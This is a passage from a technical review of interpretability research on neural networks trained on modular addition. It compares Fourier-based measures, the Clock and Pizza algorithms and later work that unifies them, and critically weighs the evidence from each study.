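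The random-label result is the clearer of the two because those networks can't have been learning addition, while the failed transformers may have been. The transformers' final test accuracies ranged from 1.8% to 13.2%, compared with about 1% for guessing. The one with weight decay of 1.0 had reached 8.2%, and some otherwise identical runs didn't generalise until around step 20,000. A rising IPR in that transformer could therefore reflect a real mechanism that was forming too slowly to finish before training ended.

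These controls show that a rising IPR doesn't imply that generalisation will follow. They don't settle whether the IPR is an order parameter, which depends on how high it is rather than whether it is rising. Random weights give an IPR of about 0.02 to 0.03 in this setup, and a single frequency gives 0.5. The mean over 128 neurons fluctuates very little, so a small rise can cross a threshold of three standard deviations. A random-label network could cross it and still end up far below 0.5. The mild concentration in the mirrored-split runs of Tian and colleagues is consistent with this.

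The IPR can therefore still be an order parameter in a limited sense, if generalising networks reliably end near the value for a pure wave and the controls don't. Showing this requires the distribution of final values in both groups. It also requires accounting for a counterexample, the heavily regularised networks of Manning-Coe and colleagues, which generalised with a very low mean IPR.

Mehendale and Chopra made a comparison of this kind using a measure unrelated to Fourier analysis, the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions the matrix uses. In the transformers that grokked, the effective rank of the weights feeding the hidden neurons fell by 60% on average between step 4,000 and the end of training. In the seven that didn't, it fell by 15 to 23%. In the MLPs, it fell by 10.5% with correct labels and 1.1% with random ones. The effective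 rank fell in the controls too, but the size of the fall separates the groups.

The Gini coefficient has had no such test. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random labels, but used it to check a different measure, an estimate of the weights' algorithmic complexity. Their shuffled-weight control can't show that only a generalising network would arrange its weights in waves.

### The Fourier fraction

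The IPR isn't specific to generalisation, partly because it is computed separately for each list of weights. A neuron's weights for a could form a perfect wave even if the neuron doesn't depend on b. Those weights would have the highest possible IPR, but the neuron wouldn't help compute the sum.

The Fourier fraction in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* avoids this by counting only the hidden activity that depends on a + b. To compute it, one runs all p² pairs through the network and records every hidden neuron's activation. For each neuron, one averages its activations over the p pairs with the same sum and subtracts its overall mean, which leaves the part of its activity that is a function of a + b. The Fourier fraction is the squared size of that part, summed across all neurons, divided by the total squared size of all variation around the neurons' means.

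A neuron that responds only to the input a scores zero. Among the p pairs with a given sum, a takes every value exactly once, so the neuron's average response is the same for every sum. This makes the measure more specific than the IPR, but computing it requires the correct sums of all the pairs, including those held back for testing.

The maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues provides a reference value. Besides a constant, which doesn't count, each of its squaring neurons produces the four waves of Gromov's expansion, in 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b, with amplitudes ½, ½, 1 and 1. Power is proportional to squared amplitude, so the wave in a + b has 1/(¼ + ¼ + 1 + 1), or 2/5, of the total. That share is the same for every neuron, and so for the whole layer. Even in an ideal network it is well below 1, because squaring also produces waves that the output weights have to cancel.

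*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* trained 20 networks on addition modulo p = 31. Each had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, its own random starting weights and its own random choice of training pairs. The observation window, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, was fixed before these runs were drawn. Throughout the window, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

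The networks' final value of 0.12 is close to the value that single-frequency ReLU neurons would produce, which is about 0.11. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives cos α + cos β, where α and β are the angles of its two input waves. As α and β run over the circle, its output has a mean of 4/π² and a mean square of 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 16/π⁴ ≈ 0.336. Averaging the output over pairs with the same sum leaves (2/π)|cos((α + β)/2)|, which has a variance of (4/π²)(1/2 − 4/π²) ≈ 0.038. The ratio of the second variance to the first is about 0.11. Comparing 0.12 with 2/5, which is not the reference value for ReLU neurons, would wrongly suggest that the networks were less than a third of the way to a solution.

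The measurement shows that values are comparable only between networks with the same activation function. It doesn't prove that the networks' neurons each had a single frequency, since a mixture of other patterns could give the same ratio.

The rise was gradual, with the training loss nearly flat throughout. Because activity that depends on the sum might still be useless for prediction, the researchers also fitted new output weights to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. These weights also gave over 90% accuracy on held-out pairs, so the hidden activity was useful for predicting the answer. The experiment had no random-label control. Waves in a single input can raise the IPR but, by construction, not the Fourier fraction. Nobody has yet measured the fraction in the networks that triggered the IPR test.

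### Which algorithm the networks used

Few of these studies checked how their networks combined the waves. Furuta and colleagues assumed a method based on trigonometric identities, as in Clock, because their transformer had attention. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared only the frequencies in the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested the shape of their network's embedding and found that the residues lay on a closed loop, with angles that matched their numerical order almost perfectly. This shows that the network has the circle from which both Clock and Pizza start, but it doesn't show how the network uses that circle.

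The MLPs in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* add the embeddings of a and b before the first layer, which forces the two input phases of every first-layer neuron to be equal, as in the Pizza algorithm. The transformer has no such constraint. The difference between 75% and 98.5% might therefore accompany a difference in algorithm, or it might come from the optimiser, the weight decay or the seed.

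The study takes the two frequencies its MLPs share, 6 and 21, as a sign of a common algorithm. This is weak evidence because both runs used seed 0, so they may have started from similar embeddings, and because either algorithm can work at any frequency.

Mehendale and Chopra examined the phases in one of their MLPs and found that the difference between a neuron's two input phases was spread almost evenly around the circle. The average cosine of that difference is therefore close to zero, which gives Clock logits. Their transformers had ordinary learned attention, and Zhong and colleagues found that such networks mostly use Clock too. If these transformers also used Clock, then the same algorithm can occur with about 4 frequencies in one architecture and about 34 in another.

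Rangamani's recurrent network provides the most direct check. He fitted the activity along the directions in the final hidden state that the output weights use with waves in a + b alone. The relative errors were between 0.3% and 1.7%, whereas Pizza's extra factor in a − b would have left about 19% of the variance unexplained at each frequency. None of the six frequencies is double another, so circles of doubled frequency could not have hidden that factor the way they did in the network of Yip and colleagues. This network had therefore computed the sum in the form that Clock requires. The check covers one finished network and does not track how its spectrum developed during training.

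## Experiments that move networks between Clock and Pizza

Rangamani's check identified the algorithm in one trained network. Testing whether a Fourier measure changes with the algorithm requires Clock and Pizza networks that are otherwise alike. Zhong and colleagues produced them by varying how much a transformer could use attention.

### Model A, Model B and the attention rate

The two example networks are one-layer transformers that compute a + b modulo 59. Each has 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and gives its answer at the position of b. Model B has ordinary learned attention, while Model A has constant attention, which can't multiply one embedding by the other.

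Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 steps with strong weight decay. They chose a small modulus and used a large share of the pairs for training to make the runs faster, so these runs provide little evidence about the long delay in grokking. Most runs reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest.

With two inputs, each attention head has a 2 × 2 matrix M, whose rows give the proportions in which each position draws on a and b. To make networks between Model A and Model B, they replaced M with

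M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. Model A has α = 0 and Model B has α = 1. (An early version of the paper prints the identity matrix instead of J in this formula. This must be a slip, because with α = 0 the answer position would then receive nothing from a.)

Lowering the attention rate α from 1 to 0 makes the mixture depend less on the inputs, and it also doubles the sum of the attention weights in each row, from 1 in M to 2 in J. Other weights can compensate for this change of scale, but it could still affect training.

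### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Gradient symmetricity, which is 1 for an exact Pizza, measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. If Q is the logit of candidate c for inputs a and b, and E_a and E_b are the two embeddings, it is

s = average over triples (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b),

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Using 100 random triples, Zhong and colleagues got 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A's small shortfall may come from a direct connection that adds b's embedding once more after the attention layer.

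The paper's standard example of a Clock averages 33%, while an exact Clock would average 0. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the average over 100 triples for an exact Clock with three circles would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. By this measure, the example is only partly a Clock.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the right answer, which in Pizza depends on a − b. It is

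q = (average over d of the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs).

Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. In the published version, it typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for Clock. If distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock.

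Because q is a ratio of standard deviations, it understates how much the correct logit depends on a − b. If the logit's spread is about the same at every distance, a − b accounts for 1 − q² of its variance, which is 97% in Model A and 28% in Model B. A network with q = 0.5 would count as a Clock even though a − b accounted for 75% of the variance.

q is also undefined for an exact Clock, which gives the right answer the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes the pattern of its deviations from an exact Clock. Zhong and colleagues were surprised to find that Model B's correct logits varied with a + b when they kept only one circle. They suggest that the network adds the angles almost exactly but scores the candidate answers less accurately.

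### Keeping one circle at a time

Both models have several circles in their embeddings, one for each frequency. Zhong and colleagues found them with principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The first two components form one circle, the next two another, and so on. In a test called circle isolation, they rebuilt the embedding matrix using only one of these pairs and left the rest of the network unchanged.

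With a single circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% overall but dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected if the midpoint falls too close to the centre. Model B's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

They also compared Model A's logits with the Clock and Pizza formulas derived earlier, using all 59³ combinations of a, b and c. The last two columns of the table concern a second set of circles, discussed below.

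| Isolated circle's frequency | Variance explained by Pizza formula | Variance explained by Clock formula | Frequency of accompanying circle | Variance explained by accompanying formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% | 25 | 97.56% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% | 6 | 97.23% |
| 15 | 99.28% | 75.38% | 29 | 97.69% |

As calculated earlier, the Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even in exact Pizza logits, so the 75% figures don't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock.

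Isolating the circles makes this test more reliable than fitting the full logits, because it removes the doubled frequencies that made Yip and colleagues' constant-attention network look like a Clock.

Yip and colleagues point out that these comparisons show what the ReLU layer outputs for every input but not how it computes that output. Zhong and colleagues examined the neurons in a related Pizza network, which had two hidden layers and no attention. The strongest circle fed 44 neurons in the first hidden layer. Their combined contribution to one output direction was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the midpoint's angle, so they performed the angle doubling that Pizza requires. Most neurons in that layer received substantial input from only one circle, so neuron-level sparsity was high in a network that used Pizza, as expected from the exact solutions.

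Model B answered every pair correctly with three circles. For Model A with its three main circles, the paper gives an accuracy of 91.4% (about 300 wrong answers) in the main text, but 99.7% (about 10 wrong answers) in a footnote and an appendix. The lower figure would mean that Model A relied on weaker parts of its embedding much more than Model B did, while the higher figure would mean that three circles were nearly enough for Model A too.

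### What the Fourier measures did

Zhong and colleagues also computed a Fourier measure, which they call circularity. For each of the embedding's first four principal components, they found the frequency with the most power and divided that power by the component's total. Circularity is the average of the four results:

c = ¼ × sum over l = 1 to 4 of max over k of (2/(p × sum over j of v_lj²)) × |sum over j of v_lj e^(2πijk/p)|²,

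where v_lj is the value of component l for residue j, and i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The factor of 2 merges k and −k, so a pure wave scores 1. In the terms used earlier, this is a top-1 share, computed for each direction and then averaged.

Gradient symmetricity was two-thirds lower in Model B than in Model A, and distance irrelevance was five times as high, but circularity, which measures the purity of the embedding's waves, was about 99.8% in both. This is only one pair of networks, but the result agrees with the algebra, in which changing from Pizza to Clock leaves each list of weights as a pure wave.

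The number of frequencies differed, but in a misleading way. Model A's embedding contained six, because each of its three main circles had an accompanying circle at twice its frequency. Doubling 17, 3 and 15 gives 34, 6 and 30, which are equivalent, up to sign, to 25, 6 and 29 modulo 59. Model B needed only three frequencies for perfect accuracy. If Model A's six frequencies had equal power, the participation ratio of the pooled spectrum would be 6 instead of 3, and the Gini coefficient 0.79 instead of 0.90.

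The finished Model A barely relied on its accompanying circles, so their presence does not show that Pizza needs twice as many frequencies. They gave only 16.7% accuracy without the main circles, and removing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. Accompanying circles mattered more early in training. In another constant-attention network, removing one after 600 steps lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to make up for Pizza's weak pairs, and that weight decay later reduces the network's use of them. A frequency count from the embedding can then include circles that have largely stopped affecting the output.

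The accompanying circles might still help to identify Pizza, because their frequencies are double those of the main three. If the three extra frequencies were chosen at random from the remaining 26, the chance of getting exactly these doubles would be 1 in 2,600. A measure of sparsity can't detect this pairing of k with 2k, because it measures how concentrated the power is, not which frequencies are present. Using the pairing as a test would also require knowing how often it occurs in Clock networks.

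### Training across the range of attention rates

To map where each algorithm occurs, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers from scratch at random attention rates between 0 and 1. One set had a single layer and a width (embedding size) of 128. A second set also had random widths from 32 to 512, and a third had two to four layers.

Both measures showed the circular one-layer networks changing from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock as the attention rate rose. The attention rate at which they changed increased almost linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues explain this by competition between the attention and the linear layers. In a wider network the linear layers can do more, while each attention weight is still a single number, so the network needs a higher attention rate to learn Clock.

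They then extrapolated the boundary to a width of 1,024, where Pizza should be possible even with ordinary attention. After several tries, they found a circular Pizza network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Learned attention therefore makes Clock possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The map looked much the same when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign to the input. In networks without attention, the method of combining the embeddings made a much larger difference. Networks that added the two embeddings and then applied two hidden layers were strongly Pizza-like. Networks with one hidden layer that joined the embeddings end to end usually had very high distance irrelevance, even without attention to multiply the embeddings. This fits the exact solutions, because joining the embeddings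 lets each neuron choose its two input phases independently. After circle isolation, the logits of one such network resembled Model B's but were not the same, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the difference.

### How sharp the transition is

Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp, but they also describe a continuous change with possible hybrids between the two algorithms. Their boundary lines can't show which description is right, because they come from logistic regression, which places a boundary even if the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The researchers fitted one regression to runs classified by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98%, and another to runs classified by whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. The 0.6 cut-off is inconsistent with the published text, which puts the division between Pizza and Clock at 0.4.

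The squaring networks described earlier show how much the cut-offs matter. In that family, ρ, the average cosine of the difference between the input phases, runs from 0 for Clock to 1 for the Pizza-like solution. For a single frequency, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is

(cos Δ + h) / (1 + h cos Δ), with Δ = w(a − b) and h = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²),

and its average over all pairs is simply ρ. With several frequencies the average is somewhat higher, but it still changes smoothly. Gradient symmetricity therefore works as an order parameter for this family.

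Distance irrelevance behaves differently. The correct logit is proportional to 1 + ρ cos Δ, so without noise q would be 0 for every ρ above zero. Suppose we add random variation with a standard deviation of 5% of the average correct logit. For one frequency, the two measures then have these calculated values:

| ρ | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
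| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

As ρ falls steadily, distance irrelevance (q) stays low over most of the range, then rises steeply near the Clock end. A steep rise in q is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changes abruptly. The two cut-offs are also at opposite ends of the range, at ρ = 0.98 for gradient symmetricity and about 0.09 for distance irrelevance.

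Real transformers can depart from this pattern. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 0.33 would correspond to a distance irrelevance of about 0.2 in the table, but its actual distance irrelevance is 0.85. In the published plot, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always have a gradient symmetricity close to 1. If networks were spread evenly along a continuum like the one in the table, many would combine low distance irrelevance with intermediate gradient symmetricity. Few do, which is better evidence for two separate groups than the fitted boundaries are. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found considerable overlap between constant-attention and learned-attention networks on both measures.

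When Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with full attention, they saw a Pizza-like pattern in the correct logits early in the run, which slowly disappeared. This suggests that a network can pass through intermediate states on its way to Clock, although it doesn't show that training can end in one.

A stronger test of sharpness would check whether the transition between Clock and Pizza steepens as the system grows, as Bi and colleagues did for grokking. Zhong and colleagues varied the width to locate the boundary, not to measure how quickly the networks changed on either side of it, and they used only one modulus. To look for coexisting phases, one could train networks from many seeds at an attention rate near the boundary and see whether their gradient symmetricity splits into two clusters. At width 1,024, Pizza appeared only after several tries, which suggests that the random seed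 can decide the outcome.

### Networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks out of their main maps. They plotted only those with a circularity of at least 99.5%, which made up 34.31% of the one-layer runs, 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The networks excluded from these maps had all reached perfect accuracy too. When the researchers put the excluded one-layer networks back, the plots became noisier.

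Circularity is itself a Fourier measure, so filtering on it affects the search for an order parameter. Among the networks that pass, circularity can vary by at most half a percentage point, so the map can't show whether it changes with the algorithm. The finding that networks learn Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones applies to the minority that pass the filter.

In the excluded networks, some embeddings formed a line and others a looping three-dimensional curve. McCracken and colleagues reproduced the loops, known as Lissajous curves, and attributed them to plotting principal components with different frequencies against each other. In their example, a network for addition modulo 91, the first and second components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, but the first and third had frequencies 35 and 8 and formed a loop. Such a network still has ordinary waves, so the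 shape can be explained without a new algorithm.

They say this resolves the puzzle of non-circular embeddings, but it doesn't explain why a network would fail the filter. Circularity uses the best frequency for each component separately, so a component with frequency 35 and another with frequency 8 would both score 1. A low score means at least one component mixes several frequencies.

Such mixing can occur even when the embedding contains just two clean circles. Principal components are ordered by strength, so if the two circles are equally strong, their four directions can be combined in any way without changing the ordering. One component might then be an equal mixture of two waves, with a top share of only 50%. Some of the excluded networks may therefore be ordinary Clocks or Pizzas. A spectrum summed over all embedding coordinates would help to find them, because this mixing doesn't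 affect it.

The line, which appeared when Zhong and colleagues plotted a first principal component with the residues in a different order, is harder to dismiss. If that order moves through the residues in equal steps, the component is a sawtooth wave, which rises steadily and then drops back. For p = 59, its strongest frequency has 61% of the power and its IPR is 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 equally strong frequencies. The spectrum is less concentrated than a pure wave's but much more concentrated than that of random weights, which would have an IPR of about 0.07.

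An intermediate IPR could therefore come from a network that is still learning, a combination of two clean waves or a finished solution with a different shape. Fourier sparsity can rank all of these, but the ranking doesn't order networks from Pizza to Clock. Non-circular solutions were especially common in deeper networks and also appeared at low attention rates, so the average sparsity of an unfiltered set of networks could change with depth or attention rate only because the proportion of non-circular solutions changes.

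## Re-examinations of the Clock and Pizza distinction across many networks

Zhong and colleagues distinguished Clock from Pizza mainly by the logits and gradients of whole networks. McCracken and colleagues, followed by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (largely the same group), examined the inputs to hidden neurons in many more networks and concluded that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. Their measurements support much of this claim, but they also show a difference between constant and learned attention that the unified account doesn't explain.

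### What first-layer neurons receive

In an ideal attention-based Clock, the attention layer does the multiplication, so the hidden neurons receive waves in a + b. In Pizza, they receive one wave in a plus one wave in b. McCracken and colleagues call waves in one input first-order and waves in a + b second-order.

Their "simple neuron model" is purely first-order. It is Gromov's exact solution, including the phase condition φ1 + φ2 = φ3, but without the squaring, so it can also describe ReLU networks.

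McCracken and colleagues fitted this model to MLPs and to transformers with constant or learned attention, each with one to four layers. They tried ten learning rates and a wide range of weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. First-order waves fitted the first layer very well in every architecture. When they replaced the neurons with their fitted waves, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy for much of the range of settings tested. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because it shows that the networks don't need what the fit leaves out to get the answer.

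In later layers, first-order waves were still enough for the MLPs, but the transformers also needed second-order waves. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) therefore describes both attention types as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and the logits.

In one-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons, some neurons had a second, weaker frequency, but these neurons became rarer as the width increased to 16,384. Neuron-level sparsity can therefore change with width even when the network combines its inputs in the same way.

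### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The Chinese remainder theorem splits one modular sum into several smaller ones. For example, 50 + 51 mod 91 can be worked out from sums mod 7 and mod 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing 50 and 51 by 7 leaves remainders 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 mod 13. The numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so 50 + 51 = 10 mod 91.

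A wave can group numbers by their remainders. With p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 residues, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 7. A wave of frequency 7 does the same for remainders after division by 13. Each set of numbers that share a remainder is a coset.

A prime modulus has no cosets of this kind, only approximate ones. Model A, the Pizza example of Zhong and colleagues, has p = 59 and uses frequency 15. Since 15 × 4 = 60, one more than 59, adding 4 to a number shifts this wave by only 1/59 of a cycle. A neuron that responds strongly to some number a therefore responds almost as strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency has its own approximate coset around the right answer, and with several frequencies only the right answer is near the peak of every wave. This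 is their approximate Chinese remainder theorem, which includes the logarithmic frequency count described earlier.

They then examined the published weights of Model A and of Model B, the Clock example. Counting through the residues in steps of four turns a wave of frequency 15 into a wave of frequency 1, and a similar renumbering works for every other frequency. After renumbering, neurons from the two models look almost the same. In both models, each group of neurons that share a frequency raises the logits on an approximate coset around a + b.

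This comparison is based on plots from one network of each type, and the description is general enough to fit many mechanisms. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The Clock and Pizza formulas both have a peak at a + b for each frequency, so both fit the template even if they combine the inputs differently.

McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. In this sense, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. But Zhong and colleagues' claim was about how a network implements the step of combining a with b, so the shared template doesn't refute it.

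The evidence that networks favour exact cosets is also mixed. With a modulus of 66, all architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, but with a modulus of 91, MLPs trained from 100,000 seeds used all frequencies about equally often. The theorem is therefore a helpful analogy for how frequencies work together, but there is less evidence that training selects for the factors of the modulus.

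### Discs and toruses

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the combination step through the input phases. Suppose φ1 = φ2 = φ in every neuron of a given frequency. The input to such a neuron is then

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

These neurons all depend on the same two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. Over all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons together depend on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points with these coordinates form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and the other for b.

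Their theorem states this in terms of the matrix with a row for each pair of inputs and a column for each neuron. Its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is almost surely 2 for tied phases and 4 for independent phases.

The disc is a linear projection of the torus, made by adding the torus's coordinates in pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly conclude that the two belong to one family, but the projection loses information. Each pair of inputs has its own point on the torus, and the projection sends all pairs of opposite inputs near the centre of the disc, which makes Pizza weak on those pairs.

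The rank also describes networks between the two extremes poorly, because even a slight mismatch between the phases raises it from 2 to 4. A graded measure is the share of the neurons' input variance that lies in the plane of the disc. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, this share is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average of cos(φ1 − φ2), as before. The share is 100% for tied phases, 95% for ρ = 0.9 and 50% for independent phases.

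### Phases in 703 networks of each type

To find out which case occurs in practice, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each of four types, all on addition modulo 59:

- **MLP-Add** adds the two embeddings before the hidden layer, which forces the phases to be equal.
- **MLP-Concat** joins the embeddings end to end, which leaves the phases free.
- **Attention 0.0** is the transformer with constant attention, associated with Pizza.
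- **Attention 1.0** is the transformer with learned attention, associated with Clock.

An architecture's phase alignment distribution is the distribution, over many neurons and networks, of the pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most. A neuron with tied phases peaks where a = b, on the diagonal of the addition table. The distribution was concentrated near the diagonal for both attention types, with slightly more spread for learned attention, but covered much of the table for MLP-Concat.

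They compared the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This starts from a similarity score for two points, which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

It is zero for identical distributions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also calculated it for gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, using all input pairs and candidate answers instead of a random sample.

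| Architectures compared | Peak positions | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
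| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

(A figure in the same paper gives 0.024 instead of 0.034 for the first entry.)

The two attention types are much closer to each other in peak position than either is to MLP-Concat. Every difference in the table is statistically significant, but significance means little for the smallest differences because the peak comparisons used 20,000 points per architecture, enough to detect very slight differences.

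Peak positions are a rough measure of phase. A phase difference of 1/59 of a cycle moves the peak four residues off the diagonal at frequency 15, but 29 residues at frequency 2. Distances from the diagonal can therefore be compared across frequencies only after renumbering the residues. The paper describes a renumbering but doesn't include it in the definition of the phase alignment distribution.

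A more direct comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs of the first-layer neurons with an exact disc, an exact torus and the circle that an ideal Clock would send to its neurons. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

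| Architecture | CKA with disc | CKA with torus | CKA with Clock circle | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | 0.998 | 0.706 | About 0 | 1.00 |
| Constant attention | 0.988 | 0.699 | About 0 | 1.00 |
| Learned attention | 0.974 | 0.689 | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| MLP-Concat | 0.707 | 0.994 | About 0 | 0.01 |

An exact disc and an exact torus have a CKA of 1/√2 (about 0.707) with each other, so a value of 0.7 here does not mean that a representation is 70% torus. The quantity ρ is √2 times the ratio of the disc value to the torus value, minus 1. Noise and waves of other kinds lower both values by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

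The strongest evidence for the unified account is that the phases are almost perfectly tied in both attention types, including the one that Zhong and colleagues associated with Clock. The peaks may look more spread out because weak neurons count as much as strong ones in that measure, whereas CKA gives strong neurons more weight.

### Later layers and logits

For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending. They counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in each layer's representation. These counts are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc; 1, 1 and 0 for a circle; and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. The researchers used 100 seeds for each architecture at each depth from one to three layers.

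In the first layer, MLP-Add and both attention types mostly formed discs, while MLP-Concat formed a torus. From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the attention types had either discs or circles, and MLP-Concat went directly from a torus to a circle. The two attention types were nearly identical at every depth, although learned attention had fewer discs in the later layers.

These counts ignore distances, which limits what we can learn from them about Clock and Pizza. An ideal Clock's logits form a clean circle, but Pizza's weak pairs lie close to the centre, so its logits form a ring with a tiny hole. When the researchers checked cases by hand, they found that the topological method often missed small holes and labelled such rings as discs.

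Both attention types produced rings in the logits, with signal strength that depended on a − b. In an ideal Clock it would not, so the learned-attention networks were not ideal Clocks. The result does not show that an ideal Clock and Pizza are the same.

CKA can measure how Clock-like a network's logits are. If a frequency's logits are a wave in a + b − c multiplied by a strength that depends only on a − b, their CKA with a perfect circle equals the main wave's share of their power. For the exact solutions calculated earlier, that share was 1 for Clock and 0.81 for Pizza. The trained networks scored 0.926 for MLP-Add, 0.940 for constant attention, 0.941 for learned attention and 0.986 for MLP-Concat. By this measure, learned attention made the logits no more Clock-like than constant attention did. Even MLP-Add was well above 0.81, perhaps because the doubled frequencies can hide Pizza's extra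 factor.

### Whether the ideal Clock ever arises

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the ideal Clock, in which attention gives the neurons a finished wave in a + b, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their theorem doesn't prove this by itself, because it assumes that the neurons receive only first-order waves. The evidence is that second-order waves in the first layer of learned-attention networks had only about 1.2% as much variance as first-order waves, judging by the measured CKA values.

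If "Clock" means a pattern of logits, it does arise, and MLP-Concat is the best example among the four architectures. MLP-Concat has free phases and its logits are close to a circle, as the exact solutions predict. It is also at the opposite extreme from MLP-Add on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures. The distinction between tied and free phases is therefore large, but it separates MLP-Concat from the other three architectures much better than it separates learned attention from constant attention.

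The training settings limit how far the conclusion extends. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues. They trained on 90% of the addition table, while Zhong and colleagues used 80% and Nanda and colleagues used 30% for their grokking transformer. Learned attention also had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of constant attention. A controlled comparison would vary only the attention rate and include training sets small enough to cause a long delay before generalisation.

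Another problem is that the comparisons group networks by architecture rather than by algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had already found a Pizza network with learned attention, so they would expect some overlap between the two attention types. Pooled distributions can't show whether a minority of the learned-attention networks resemble Model B. Determining this would require measuring the phases, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance of each network separately.

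### The difference that remains

Gradient symmetricity still separates the two attention types clearly, with an MMD of 0.775. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label this a very strong difference in their table, but write in their text that the two types are very close under all metrics. Distance irrelevance separates them much less, with an MMD of 0.208. The two types' ranges overlap on both measures, so neither measure can always identify a single network's attention type.

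MMD mostly reflects how little two distributions overlap, so two tightly packed groups can have a high MMD even if their values are close. The 0.775 therefore does not imply a large gap in gradient symmetricity. Tight packing probably also explains why constant attention has a higher MMD from MLP-Add in the table than learned attention does, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe constant attention's gradient symmetricity as closer to MLP-Add's.

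They suggest that both measures only detect whether a network's input phases differ. This explanation fits the two MLPs, which are at opposite extremes. It doesn't fully fit the transformers, because two groups with almost the same phases differ more in gradient symmetricity than it predicts.

Attention could account for the difference. When attention is learned, changing an embedding also changes the proportions in which the network mixes the two inputs, which adds a term to the gradient that constant attention lacks. The network produces its output at the position of b, so b's embedding affects these proportions in a way that a's doesn't. The gradients can therefore be asymmetric even if the hidden neurons have tied phases.

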